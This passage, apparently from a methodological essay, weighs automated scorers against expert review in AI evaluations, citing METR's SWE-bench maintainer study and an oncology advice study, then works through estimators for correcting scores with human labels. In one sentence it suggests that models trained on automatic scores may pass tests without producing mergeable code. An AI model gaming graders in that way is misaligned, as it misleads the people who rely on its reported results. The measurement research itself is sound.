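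These differences can affect which model looks best, and so which one a team chooses. The researchers also converted both sets of results into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Based on the grader, GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes, second to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50. Based on the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5's horizon fell to 2 minutes, tied for last with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell to 8. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are of similar length, so the exact order is not very reliable.

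METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study covers part of one benchmark with one agent setup, and its newest model dates from 2025. The grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, as one would expect if training on automatic scores were widening the gap. But the researchers call this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5, and the difference drops to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were state of the art at release.

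### What the gap says about the test score

The main analysis can't find good changes that the tests wrongly failed, because it counts every failing change as one the maintainers would reject. The researchers checked the 31 failing changes, across 27 problems, and found one problem where the grader had rejected valid work. That is reassuring, but they didn't choose the changes at random. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in most of the 138 often-failed problems it audited, including many tests that reject correct code. Any mergeable change that the tests wrongly fail makes the true gap smaller.

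Fitness to merge is also a different estimand from passing the tests, so the gap limits what anyone can conclude from a SWE-bench score but doesn't show that the test results are wrong. If the claim is that a change fixes the problem, a maintainer who finds a bug in a passing change has found a false positive, but a complaint about style is irrelevant. All the rejections, and so the full 24-point gap, count against the score only if the claim is that the change is fit to merge.

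Some outside evidence suggests that the maintainers' decisions reflect usefulness better than deterministic scoring does. In early 2025, when leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR published a study in which open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The result surprised the researchers, who say the maintainers' low acceptance rate perhaps makes it slightly less surprising. This support is modest because the slowdown could have other causes.

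METR's comparison from August 2025 has a more dramatic result but provides weaker evidence. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed all the tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). The researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the code and had no human-written changes to compare it with, so readers can't tell how much of the zero reflects strict reviewing. This matters a good deal because maintainers in the later study turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had merged.

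The two studies also used different standards. All four passing changes in the 2025 study lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that maintainers in the 2026 study were told to ignore. Ignoring it wouldn't have made the 2025 changes acceptable, because each had at least two other faults. But the 2025 tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

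In the 2025 comparison, the researchers also estimated how long a person would need to make each change mergeable, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't capture. The average was 26 minutes for changes that had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the originals, but a manager deciding whether to use an agent would probably learn more from the 26-minute average than from the count of zero mergeable changes.

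### A cancer study with experts from the start

*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) used a blinded expert rating as its primary endpoint. It had no fixed score, unlike the software research, which added experts to an existing one. The study compared advice from five AI systems on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose treatments change quickly. Three were general-purpose models. The other two were Myelo, a chatbot that looks up outside information, and HopeAI, which works in several steps and uses tools to gather and analyse trial results.

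Each system answered 50 clinical scenarios. The researchers removed the model names and put all the answers in one font and layout. Three haematologist-oncologists, doctors who specialise in blood cancers, then rated every answer.

The researchers chose accuracy as the primary endpoint because it most directly reflects agreement with evidence-based guidelines. The doctors scored it from 1 (inaccurate) to 4 (completely accurate), and used similar scales for relevance and comprehensiveness. They also recorded whether an answer contained fabricated information, whether a clinician could use it without editing, and how the five answers to each scenario ranked.

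| System | Mean accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Ratings of mostly or completely accurate | Ratings of usable without editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI | 3.12 (3.02–3.22) | 82.0% | 25.3% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 2.78 (2.67–2.90) | 64.7% | 6.0% |
| Myelo | 2.64 (2.51–2.77) | 58.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.57 (2.43–2.70) | 50.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.49 (2.37–2.61) | 48.0% | 4.0% |

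HopeAI's answers were mostly or completely accurate in 82% of ratings and ready to use in about a quarter, though the paper gives 33% for readiness elsewhere. So even with experts as judges, how good a system looks depends on how the question is worded. A company advertising the 82% would need to make clear that it doesn't measure whether doctors can rely on the answers.

A program could have caught some of the faults the doctors found. Four systems recommended belantamab mafodotin, a drug that had left the market, and a search for its name would have found this. Other faults depended on the patient's treatment history. Three systems suggested teclistamab or elranatamab after two or three earlier lines of treatment, when US approval required at least four. Several failed to consider the implications of giving a patient a second drug aimed at the same target as the first. To write fixed rules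 for all of this, researchers would have to write down much of what an oncologist knows.

Using expert judgement as the primary endpoint kept the study small. Three doctors each read 250 answers, and those 750 readings covered only one disease and one answer from each system to each scenario. The researchers ran the systems at a setting where the same question can produce different answers, so some differences on individual scenarios may be due to chance. If a program had done the scoring, they could have collected 20 answers to every scenario with little extra effort.

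The result is also hard to check. At least one author is affiliated with HopeAI's company, and the doctors' agreement on the accuracy of HopeAI's answers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.04), although the researchers attribute this partly to scores bunched near the top of the scale. The paper dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives o1-preview's release date as September 2024, which can't both be right. These problems don't show that HopeAI's lead is false. The data are online, so another panel could rate the answers again, but that would mean finding and paying three more specialists.

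### Experts vary, drift and go home

Defenders of the fixed score can accept that it is a proxy and reply that an expert's verdict is also a proxy, and a less consistent one. A maintainer may merge code that isn't useful, and an oncologist's rating may not match whether the patient gets better.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes that AI agents had proposed to speed up software in 582 projects. Maintainers merged 57% of the changes they closed. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, while the researchers found little difference in content between accepted and rejected changes. When they re-ran 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the claimed speed-up, three delivered less, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse. A timed run is better evidence of a speed-up than an experienced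 maintainer's opinion.

Those maintainers could see who had submitted each change. METR hid this from its reviewers, so reputation should influence a blinded panel less. Hiding the author doesn't make reviewers equally strict, though. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether the agents did worse work on pytest or had a stricter reviewer.

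Standards also change over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* reports that projects have become less likely to merge some kinds of agent-written changes, such as tests and simulation code. It suggests several possible reasons, including stricter reviews and rising expectations. If a panel met again after a year and its judgements differed, it would be similarly unclear whether the models or the reviewers had changed. Researchers could guard against this by including the same human-written work in every round, because a fall in how much of it the panel accepted would show that the standard had changed.

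Most expert panels meet only once because of the cost. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and by human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the main results use nine comparisons per task for each model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The researchers released an automated grader as a cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute for the experts.

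*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used GDPval's tasks and also counted how often the AI's work wins or ties. But it replaced the professional judges with a blinded language model, so any difference between its win rates and GDPval's could come from the judges as well as the AI systems. SWE-bench's tests don't have this problem, because anyone can run the same tests on next year's model.

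### When each argument wins

Expert judgement should be the primary endpoint when the claim goes beyond what researchers can write down as a rule and they can pay for enough reading to settle it. The soundness of cancer treatment advice is one such claim. The researchers must still fix the details of the review in advance. They also need something like the 47 human-written changes in the maintainer study, without which the gap in that study would have looked almost 11 points wider for reasons nobody could have identified.

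The case for using the fixed score is stronger when the claim is about what the rule measures, such as whether code passes its tests or runs faster. It is also stronger when people need to compare results across many models or several years, because the scorer stays the same while the panel changes. If the researchers expect a small difference between the arms, disagreement among the experts could easily hide it, and a rule whose errors are similar in both arms may detect it better.

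If the bank only wants to know whether the new prompt produces more promises of a guaranteed return, it can keep the pattern search as the primary endpoint, provided the search is reasonably accurate. If it wants to tell its board that the new prompt doesn't mislead customers, it should pay for the 200 hours of review and make the compliance officers' judgement the primary endpoint. It will probably still want to keep the pattern search, because the prompt will change again next month and the bank won't pay for another 200 hours.

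## The case for merging scores and reviews into one estimate

When the prompt changes again next month, the bank could rerun its pattern search and pay experts to label a few hundred of the scored answers. It could then compare the labels with the scores to see how often the scorer is wrong and in which direction. People who favour merging think it is wasteful to report separate results from the scores and the labels when the labels could correct the scores.

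Merging addresses a weakness in each of the other two views. It uses the experts' labels to remove the scorer's average error, and the scores to reduce the random error that comes from experts reading only a sample of the outputs.

The basic estimator is the scorer's average over all outputs plus the average difference between label and score in a random reviewed sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R} (y_i - s_i)$$

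Here $s_i$ is 1 if the scorer passes output $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the reviewers' label for the same output. The study has $N$ outputs, and the reviewers read a random sample $R$ of $n$ of them. If the scorer passes too many outputs, the labels in the sample will tend to be lower than the scores, and the second term will reduce the total by about the right amount.

### A worked example

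Suppose a program scores 2,000 outputs and passes 60% of them. The researchers draw 200 at random and blinded reviewers label each one.

| | Reviewers pass | Reviewers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 106 | 18 | 124 |
| Scorer fails | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The scorer passes 14 more of these 200 outputs than the reviewers do, a difference of 7 percentage points. Subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected rate of 53%.

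The merged estimate is lower than the reviewers' 55% because the sample probably contains slightly too many good outputs. The scorer passes 62% of the sampled outputs but only 60% of the full set. Researchers could not detect this difference from the reviewers' labels alone.

The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves an estimate, comes from the two parts of the formula. For the first part, the variance of the scorer's average is 0.60 × 0.40 / 2,000, or 0.00012. For the second, the difference between label and score is −1 for 18 outputs, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 178. The average of its square is 22/200, or 0.11. Subtracting the square of its mean (0.07² = 0.0049) leaves a variance of 0.1051 per output, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00053. The two parts add up to about 0.00065, and the square root is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. (The 200 outputs are also among the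 2,000, so the parts aren't quite independent. An exact calculation gives 2.4.)

With the human labels alone, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 / 200, and the standard error is 3.5 points. Without the scores, the reviewers would have had to read about 380 outputs to match the merged estimate's standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 58% for the merged estimate and from 48% to 62% for the labels alone. Only the merged interval excludes the scorer's original 60%.

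### Where the idea comes from

By 1970 statisticians had a method called double sampling for studies with two measuring instruments, one cheap and fallible, the other expensive and accurate. They used the cheap one on every unit and the accurate one on a subsample, and worked out how to split a budget between the two. To estimate the overall rate, they first estimated the share of true cases among units with each cheap reading. In the example, the reviewers passed 85.5% of the sampled outputs that the scorer passed and 5.3% of those it failed. The scorer passed 60% of the full set and failed 40%, so the estimated pass rate is 0.60 × 0.855 + 0.40 × 0.053, or 53.4%.

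*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) brought a similar idea to machine learning. Its method is for scientists with a small set of real measurements and many predictions from a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. For a simple average, its estimator is essentially the formula above. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions, and they get narrower as the predictions improve. A bad scorer therefore widens the intervals but doesn't bias the estimate.

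*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for social scientists called design-based supervised learning, developed for large collections of documents. A researcher might use a language model to mark which social media posts contain hate speech, then study how that varies with the poster's age or politics. In one simulation, the automated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals built on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. This happens because the errors aren't random. If they are more common in some kinds of documents than in others, they look like real differences between those documents.

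Their method requires the researchers to control which documents the experts read and to know each document's probability of selection, $\pi_i$, which must be above zero. Each document then gets a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the predicted label and $r_i$ is 1 if an expert read the document and 0 otherwise. In the example above, every output has a 10% chance of review. If the scorer's verdict serves as the prediction, an output that the scorer passed and a reviewer failed gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. One that the scorer failed and a reviewer passed gets +10. These values are meaningless for a single output, but their average over all 2,000 is (1,200 − 14 × 10) / 2,000, which is again 53%.

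This form has two advantages over the basic one. The chance of review can differ between outputs, so reviewers can read more of the doubtful ones, as long as the analysis weights them accordingly. The prediction can also use more than the score. For example, the bank could predict the experts' label from the pattern search, the answer's length and the question's topic. Egami and colleagues fit the prediction model on one part of the expert-labelled data and apply it to another, so that no document's label helps to predict itself. Across 18 datasets, their estimates had low bias and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

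### When the score adds little

The gain in the worked example depends on the scorer and the reviewers mostly agreeing. If their verdicts were unrelated, but each still passed as many outputs as before, the reviewed sample would contain about 56 disagreements one way and 42 the other. The corrected rate would still be 53%, but its standard error would be 5.0 points, compared with 3.5 points from the labels alone, because the scores would only add noise. With these pass rates, the gain disappears once the scorer and reviewers disagree on about 46 of the 200 outputs.

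*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, $\lambda$, for how much to trust the scores:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_R + \lambda\,(\bar{s} - \bar{s}_R)$$

The weighted estimate starts from the reviewers' average in the sample, $\bar{y}_R$, and adjusts it by a weight times the gap between the scorer's average on all outputs, $\bar{s}$, and on the sample, $\bar{s}_R$. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between score and label, so the weight falls to zero when they are unrelated. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone, at least in large samples.

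In the example, the best weight is about 0.80, which gives 55% − 0.80 × 2 points, or 53.4%. This matches the double-sampling result above because the two methods do the same thing for yes-or-no labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in this case the tuned estimator reaches the best precision possible in large samples without further assumptions. So for pass-or-fail scores, the newer methods can't be much more precise than what statisticians had in 1970, but they can also handle other kinds of scores and analyses.

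### Correcting from the scorer's error rates

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes, and they usually correct for those mistakes. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Its correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, adjusts that share using only the test's recall and false-positive rate.

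For a scorer, a "case" is an output that deserves to pass. The scorer passes some outputs correctly and some by mistake, so its pass rate is

$$p = \text{recall} \times \theta + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

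In the example, recall is 106/110, or 96.4%, and the false-positive rate is 18/90, or 20%. The corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.964 − 0.20), or 52.4%.

The formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, so it magnifies errors when the two are close. If recall is 55% and the false-positive rate is 45%, it divides by 0.10, and every error in the numerator grows tenfold. A pass rate of 50% would give a corrected rate of 50%, but a pass rate of 52% would give 70%. If the two rates are equal, the scorer passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate doesn't depend on how many outputs are good, and the formula divides by zero.

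Correcting for a good test's errors can also give an unreliable estimate when the outcome is rare. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimate HIV prevalence from a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's recall of 94.1% and false-positive rate of 3.1% lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate came from a single mistake among 32 people without HIV. Without that mistake, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%.

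The formula can even produce negative rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model judge's verdicts to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a labelled set, the judge caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others (3.2%) as similar. Whenever it marked less than 3.2% of a group as similar, the formula gave a negative rate, which the researchers replaced with zero.

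For the worked example, the estimates compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 60.0% | 1.1, ignoring scoring errors |
| Human labels alone | 55.0% | 3.5 |
| Scorer plus average difference | 53.0% | 2.5 |
| The same with the best weight | 53.4% | 2.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 52.4% | 3.2 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than the other two corrections here because it uses the labels only to measure the scorer's error rates, without using the number of sampled outputs that passed. Chen and colleagues prove that the basic difference estimator is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, if the reviewed outputs are a random sample of the study's outputs.

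If they aren't, Rogan-Gladen may be the better choice. Suppose the 200 reviews came from an older batch in which only 30% of outputs deserved to pass, and the scorer's error rates were the same as before. The scorer would pass about 43% of that batch, 13 points too many, because it passes more outputs by mistake when more of them are bad. Subtracting 13 points from the new study's 60% would give 47%, which is too low, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 52%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because researchers often collect labels once and reuse them. But the error rates must stay the same, and a new prompt that changes the chatbot's wording could easily change them.

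### How many reviews merging saves

Most recent work on correcting automated scores is about model judges. The same formulas apply to a fixed-rule scorer, because they use only the scorer's verdicts and the human labels. The amount of human labeling saved depends on how well the scorer predicts those labels, so figures for a good model judge may be too optimistic for a list of text patterns.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how many human reviews a study needs. The calculation starts with $n^*$, the number of reviews that would be enough without any automated scores. It then uses $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the human label and its prediction from the score, which is 0 for a useless scorer and 1 for a perfect one. If a study scores $N$ outputs and reviews a random share $\pi$ of them, it matches the precision of $n^*$ reviews when

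$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

Kim finds that if $\rho^2$ is 0.70, a study that would otherwise need 200 reviews needs only 65 alongside 2,000 model ratings. A team that can collect 100 reviews needs only 400 ratings. In the worked example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.61, so 83 reviews and the 2,000 scores would give an estimate as precise as 200 reviews alone.

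More automated scoring can't replace all the reviews. As $N$ grows, the number of reviews needed falls towards a floor of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 in Kim's example, so going from 2,000 ratings to a million would save only five reviews. With a weak scorer, extra ratings barely reduce the number of reviews needed. For a study that would otherwise need 100 reviews, doubling the ratings from 200 to 400 cuts the requirement from 33 to 25 if $\rho^2$ is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

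Kim also considers reviewing more of the outputs on which the scorer is less reliable. This saves up to 12.9% of the reviews when $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for one group of outputs and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. For most studies, the saving is probably not worth the added complexity.

These calculations depend on knowing $\rho^2$ before the study begins, and its value usually comes from a small pilot. If the pilot makes the scorer look better than it is, the study will include too few reviews and its result will be less precise than intended. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of $\rho^2$.

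Lee and colleagues are less encouraging about saving human labels, partly because they use Rogan-Gladen. They report that about 200 human labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 points for a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate that passes 30% of outputs. This example favors the method because such a judge would pass 30% even if every output were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the judge passed 50% instead, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with the same 200 labels, compared with about 13 points for 200 human labels and no judge.

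They also worked out when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited automated scores. A scorer that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time even when the true rate is near 50%, and about 93% of the time when it is 10%. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A team with a mediocre scorer should therefore use the weighted estimator, which can fall back on the human labels.

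### Sharing one correction between arms

Having experts label outputs from only one arm of a two-arm study and applying the same error rates to both can save money, but it can also fail badly, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered academic questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

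The judge model, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Its recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates made this worse, strongly favoring the wrong model by putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for the two models gave an interval more than 100 points wide. The weighted estimator, with labels from each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead (5.9 to 23.7), about three times the true gap. Fiedler advises researchers to report the scorer's error rates separately for each model and to weaken their claims when those rates are high or differ. On this evidence, merging scores and reviews can't make a comparison reliable when the scorer is close to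 guessing on one of the models.

Even with a decent scorer, correction makes a comparison less precise. If two arms each looked like the worked example, correction would raise the standard error of their difference from 1.5 points with the raw scores to 3.6 points. If the scorer makes the same mistakes equally often in both arms, a team could miss a real difference because of the added noise.

### Whose labels count as true

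Merging treats the human labels as the truth, which is the most basic objection to it. Suppose that in the worked example the reviewers were wrong about 6 of the 18 outputs they failed and the scorer passed. The corrected rate should then be 56% instead of 53%, but the standard error would not reveal the mistake. Each reviewed output represents ten in the study, so one wrong label moves the result by half a percentage point. Kim's method assumes that human ratings are the gold standard and does not correct for inconsistent raters. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements under a rule fixed in advance.

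The merged estimate also adopts the reviewers' definition of a right answer, so it isn't a neutral compromise between the first two views. If METR's maintainers supplied the labels, for example, the corrected test score would estimate fitness to merge, and the tests would only make that estimate more precise. The benefit of merging is mainly that it requires fewer expert reviews. Someone who prefers the fixed score because its definition is public and stable has no reason to accept the corrected number as an improvement.

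Supporters can answer that every use of expert labels has these problems. A separate review with 200 mistaken labels would be just as misleading, and its interval would be wider. It would also need a good sample, because labels from a handpicked set of outputs can't support a claim about the rest. Merging does make that need harder to see, because the final number appears to rest on all 2,000 outputs.

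The team can limit the discretion that worries defenders of the fixed score by specifying the merged estimate as the primary endpoint before the study runs, including the sampling probabilities, the formula, the rule for choosing $\lambda$ and a separate correction for each arm. Even with these rules fixed, the team must also leave the scorer unchanged once the labels are in. If the researchers add phrases that their reviewers caught to the pattern list, the scorer will agree with the labels better in the reviewed sample than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. A merged primary endpoint still requires reviewers.

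A more cautious team can keep the raw score as primary and report the merged estimate as the sensitivity analysis, provided the reviewers apply the endpoint's own definition. In the bank's design, the merged estimate equals the recomputed result from step 9 if flagged and unflagged outputs are weighted correctly. The first and third views then differ only on which number should be primary.

A team with no labels can still use the Rogan-Gladen formula to see how much scoring errors could matter. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and dropping combinations that couldn't have produced the observed result. For the scorer that passes 60% of outputs, if recall is between 90% and 100% and the false-positive rate is between 10% and 30%, the true rate would be between 43% and 63%. Reviewing 200 outputs narrows that range a great deal. If the team publishes the four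 counts from the review table beside the scorer's 60%, readers who distrust the merged estimate can calculate the other estimates.

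## Which outputs are reviewed, and what the sample can show

The researchers in the last example drew their 200 outputs at random, so they could generalise from them to all 2,000. Many review sets aren't random, because a random sample consists mostly of outputs that nobody doubts. Researchers often send the experts the flagged outputs, the hard ones, or the ones on which two scorers disagree. This choice determines which errors the experts can find.

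| Outputs the experts read | What they can find | What they can't find |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged outputs | False positives, and a minimum number of true cases | Cases the scorer missed |
| A random sample of unflagged outputs | Missed cases, and an estimate of how many there are | False positives |
| Hand-picked hard cases | Ways in which the scorer fails | How often it fails |
| Outputs on which two scorers disagree | Which scorer is right more often in a dispute | Errors that both scorers make |

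Reading only the flagged outputs is enough for some claims. One confirmed flag shows that the bank's chatbot has promised a guaranteed return, but to estimate how often it does so, the experts also have to read some unflagged answers.

### The calculation for arm A

The pattern search flagged 100 of the 1,000 answers in arm A. Suppose the experts read all 100 and confirm that 80 promise a guaranteed return. They also read 90 of the 900 unflagged answers, drawn at random, and find 3 that make such a promise. Each unflagged answer had a one-in-ten chance of review, so those 3 represent an estimated 30. The estimate for arm A is therefore 80 + 30 = 110 answers, or 11.0%.

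This method is called weighting by inclusion probability. Each reviewed output counts as one divided by its chance of being in the review:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in R}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{80}{1} + \frac{3}{0.1}\right) = 0.110$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the experts find a promise in answer $i$ and 0 otherwise. The answer's chance of review, $\pi_i$, is 1 if it was flagged and 0.1 if it was not. If the experts read only flagged answers, the others have no chance of review, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

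The same labels can produce very different rates:

| Calculation | Promises | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's flags | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Confirmed flags only | 80 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
| All reviewed answers, pooled without weights | 83 | 190 | 43.7% |
| All reviewed answers, weighted | 110 | 1,000 | 11.0% |

The scorer's own rate is closer to the weighted estimate than the 8.0% rate from confirmed flags. The scorer's 20 false positives and roughly 30 misses nearly cancel out, and reviewing only the flagged outputs removes the false positives but leaves the misses. A partial review can therefore make a result less accurate, even though most readers would assume the reviewed figure was the more careful one.

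It is easy to arrive at 43.7% by mistake, even though the figure looks absurd here. The experts' labels may well arrive as one spreadsheet with 190 rows, and 43.7% is the average of the label column. That average is so high because the experts read every flagged answer but only a tenth of the others.

### Verification bias

In 1983, Begg and Greenes described the same problem in medical testing, where it is called verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy after a positive screening test, but few patients with a negative result get one. If researchers evaluate the screening test using only the patients who had a biopsy, they see most of the cases it caught and few of those it missed.

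Leaving out the weights distorts both of the scorer's error rates in arm A. The scorer flagged 80 of the 83 promises in the 190 reviewed answers, an apparent recall of 96%. With the weights, it flagged 80 of an estimated 110, or 73%. The unweighted false-positive rate is also too high, at 19% (20 of 107) instead of 2% (20 of 890). The share of flags that are correct, 80%, is the same without the weights because the experts read every flagged answer.

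Begg and Greenes's correction uses the same calculation as double sampling, and for arm A it gives the same answer as the weights. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, the chance of a biopsy doesn't depend on whether the patient has the disease. That assumption fails if doctors order biopsies for patients who tested negative but look unwell in ways nobody records.

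An AI study can satisfy the assumption by using a random number generator to choose the outputs. The assumption fails if a researcher skims the 900 unflagged answers and sends the experts the 90 most suspicious ones. If those 90 included 20 missed promises, multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 200, when the whole arm might contain only 30.

### How much 90 answers can show

Three promises in 90 answers is a rate of 3.3%, but the exact 95% interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated directly from binomial probabilities) runs from 0.7% to 9.4%. For the 900 unflagged answers, that means between 6 and 85 missed promises. The rate for arm A could therefore be anywhere from 8.6% to 16.5%, and the scorer's recall anywhere from 93% down to 49%. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the experts read a tenth of the unflagged answers and not a tiny fraction of them.)

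Even if reviewers had found no promises in the 90 answers, the upper limit would still have been 4.0%, or 36 missed promises, and recall could have been as low as 69%. In a large study, reviewers would need to read about 370 unflagged outputs and find none to lower the limit to 1%.

Checking for rare misses with random samples therefore takes a lot of reviewing. Random samples are much better at detecting a scorer that misses most cases, as a recent study of coding agents shows.

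### A study that reviewed only its flags

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of coding rules changes how AI agents write software. The agents worked with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Fixed-rule checkers searched the finished code for eight classes of bug, such as unsafe database queries.

The primary outcome was the number of checker findings that a human reviewer, blind to the arm, confirmed as real bugs. Dhuri was the only reviewer and judged all 31 findings to be false alarms. Before the review, the checker had reported 11 findings in the no-file arm and 6 in the rules-file arm, as Dhuri had predicted. After the review, all 56 matched pairs were tied at zero, and the result was inconclusive under the study's registered rules.

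The review showed that the rules file's apparent advantage came entirely from false alarms. But adjudication was part of the primary outcome, so the review wasn't a separate sensitivity analysis. Dhuri publishes the raw counts, so readers can compare the results with and without adjudication.

Dhuri also concludes that the agents wrote no real bugs of the kinds the checkers look for. A review of flagged code can't establish this, because the checkers could have missed bugs in the code they passed. A looser version of the checkers raised 49 findings, but Dhuri's review sheet covered only the original 31. The additional findings would have been an obvious place to look for missed bugs.

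The study also used a pattern search to find several kinds of statement in the agents' final messages, such as a request for confirmation before a destructive action. The review sheet for these messages had 687 rows, covering all 180 runs in which agents faced a security boundary, every flagged step from the main coding tasks, and a random fifth of the remaining steps. Twenty-one messages mentioned the rules file, and Dhuri marked them as not blind.

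The random fifth could have served as an audit sample, but in the first pass Dhuri was asked only about flags the search had raised. Dhuri also had the unflagged messages but was not asked whether the search had missed anything in them.

Later passes showed that the original search had missed messages. Dhuri ran a broader pattern search over the same messages, read the 70 new candidates it found, and confirmed 68. For requests for confirmation, the original search had flagged only 7 of the final 28. Dhuri had confirmed all 7 in the first pass, so that pass alone would have shown no errors. Among other things, the original search had missed the phrase "decision needed from a person".

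The corrections also changed which arm had the most runs where agents asked for confirmation. In the first pass, agents asked in 2 of 15 runs with no file, 1 of 15 with the rules file and 4 of 15 with the neutral file. The final counts were 11, 8 and 9, respectively.

Even the 28 is a minimum, because neither search flagged this kind of statement in 16 of the 45 relevant runs, and nobody read the messages in those runs to check for it. Dhuri also made the later passes after opening the key to the arms, although the export for the second pass showed only an identifier, the type of flag and the matched phrase. None of the study's registered verdicts depends on these messages.

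A small random sample of the unflagged runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem while the review was still blind. The first search left 38 of the 45 runs unflagged, and at least 21 of those 38 contained a request for confirmation. If Dhuri had read five of the 38 at random, the chance of finding at least one missed request would have been about 99%.

### Audits of difficult tasks

Researchers often review difficult cases first because they expect the scorer to fail there. This is a sensible way to debug a scorer, as in *Committed Before Reasoning*, but the failure rate in such a set depends on how the researchers chose the cases.

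OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised.

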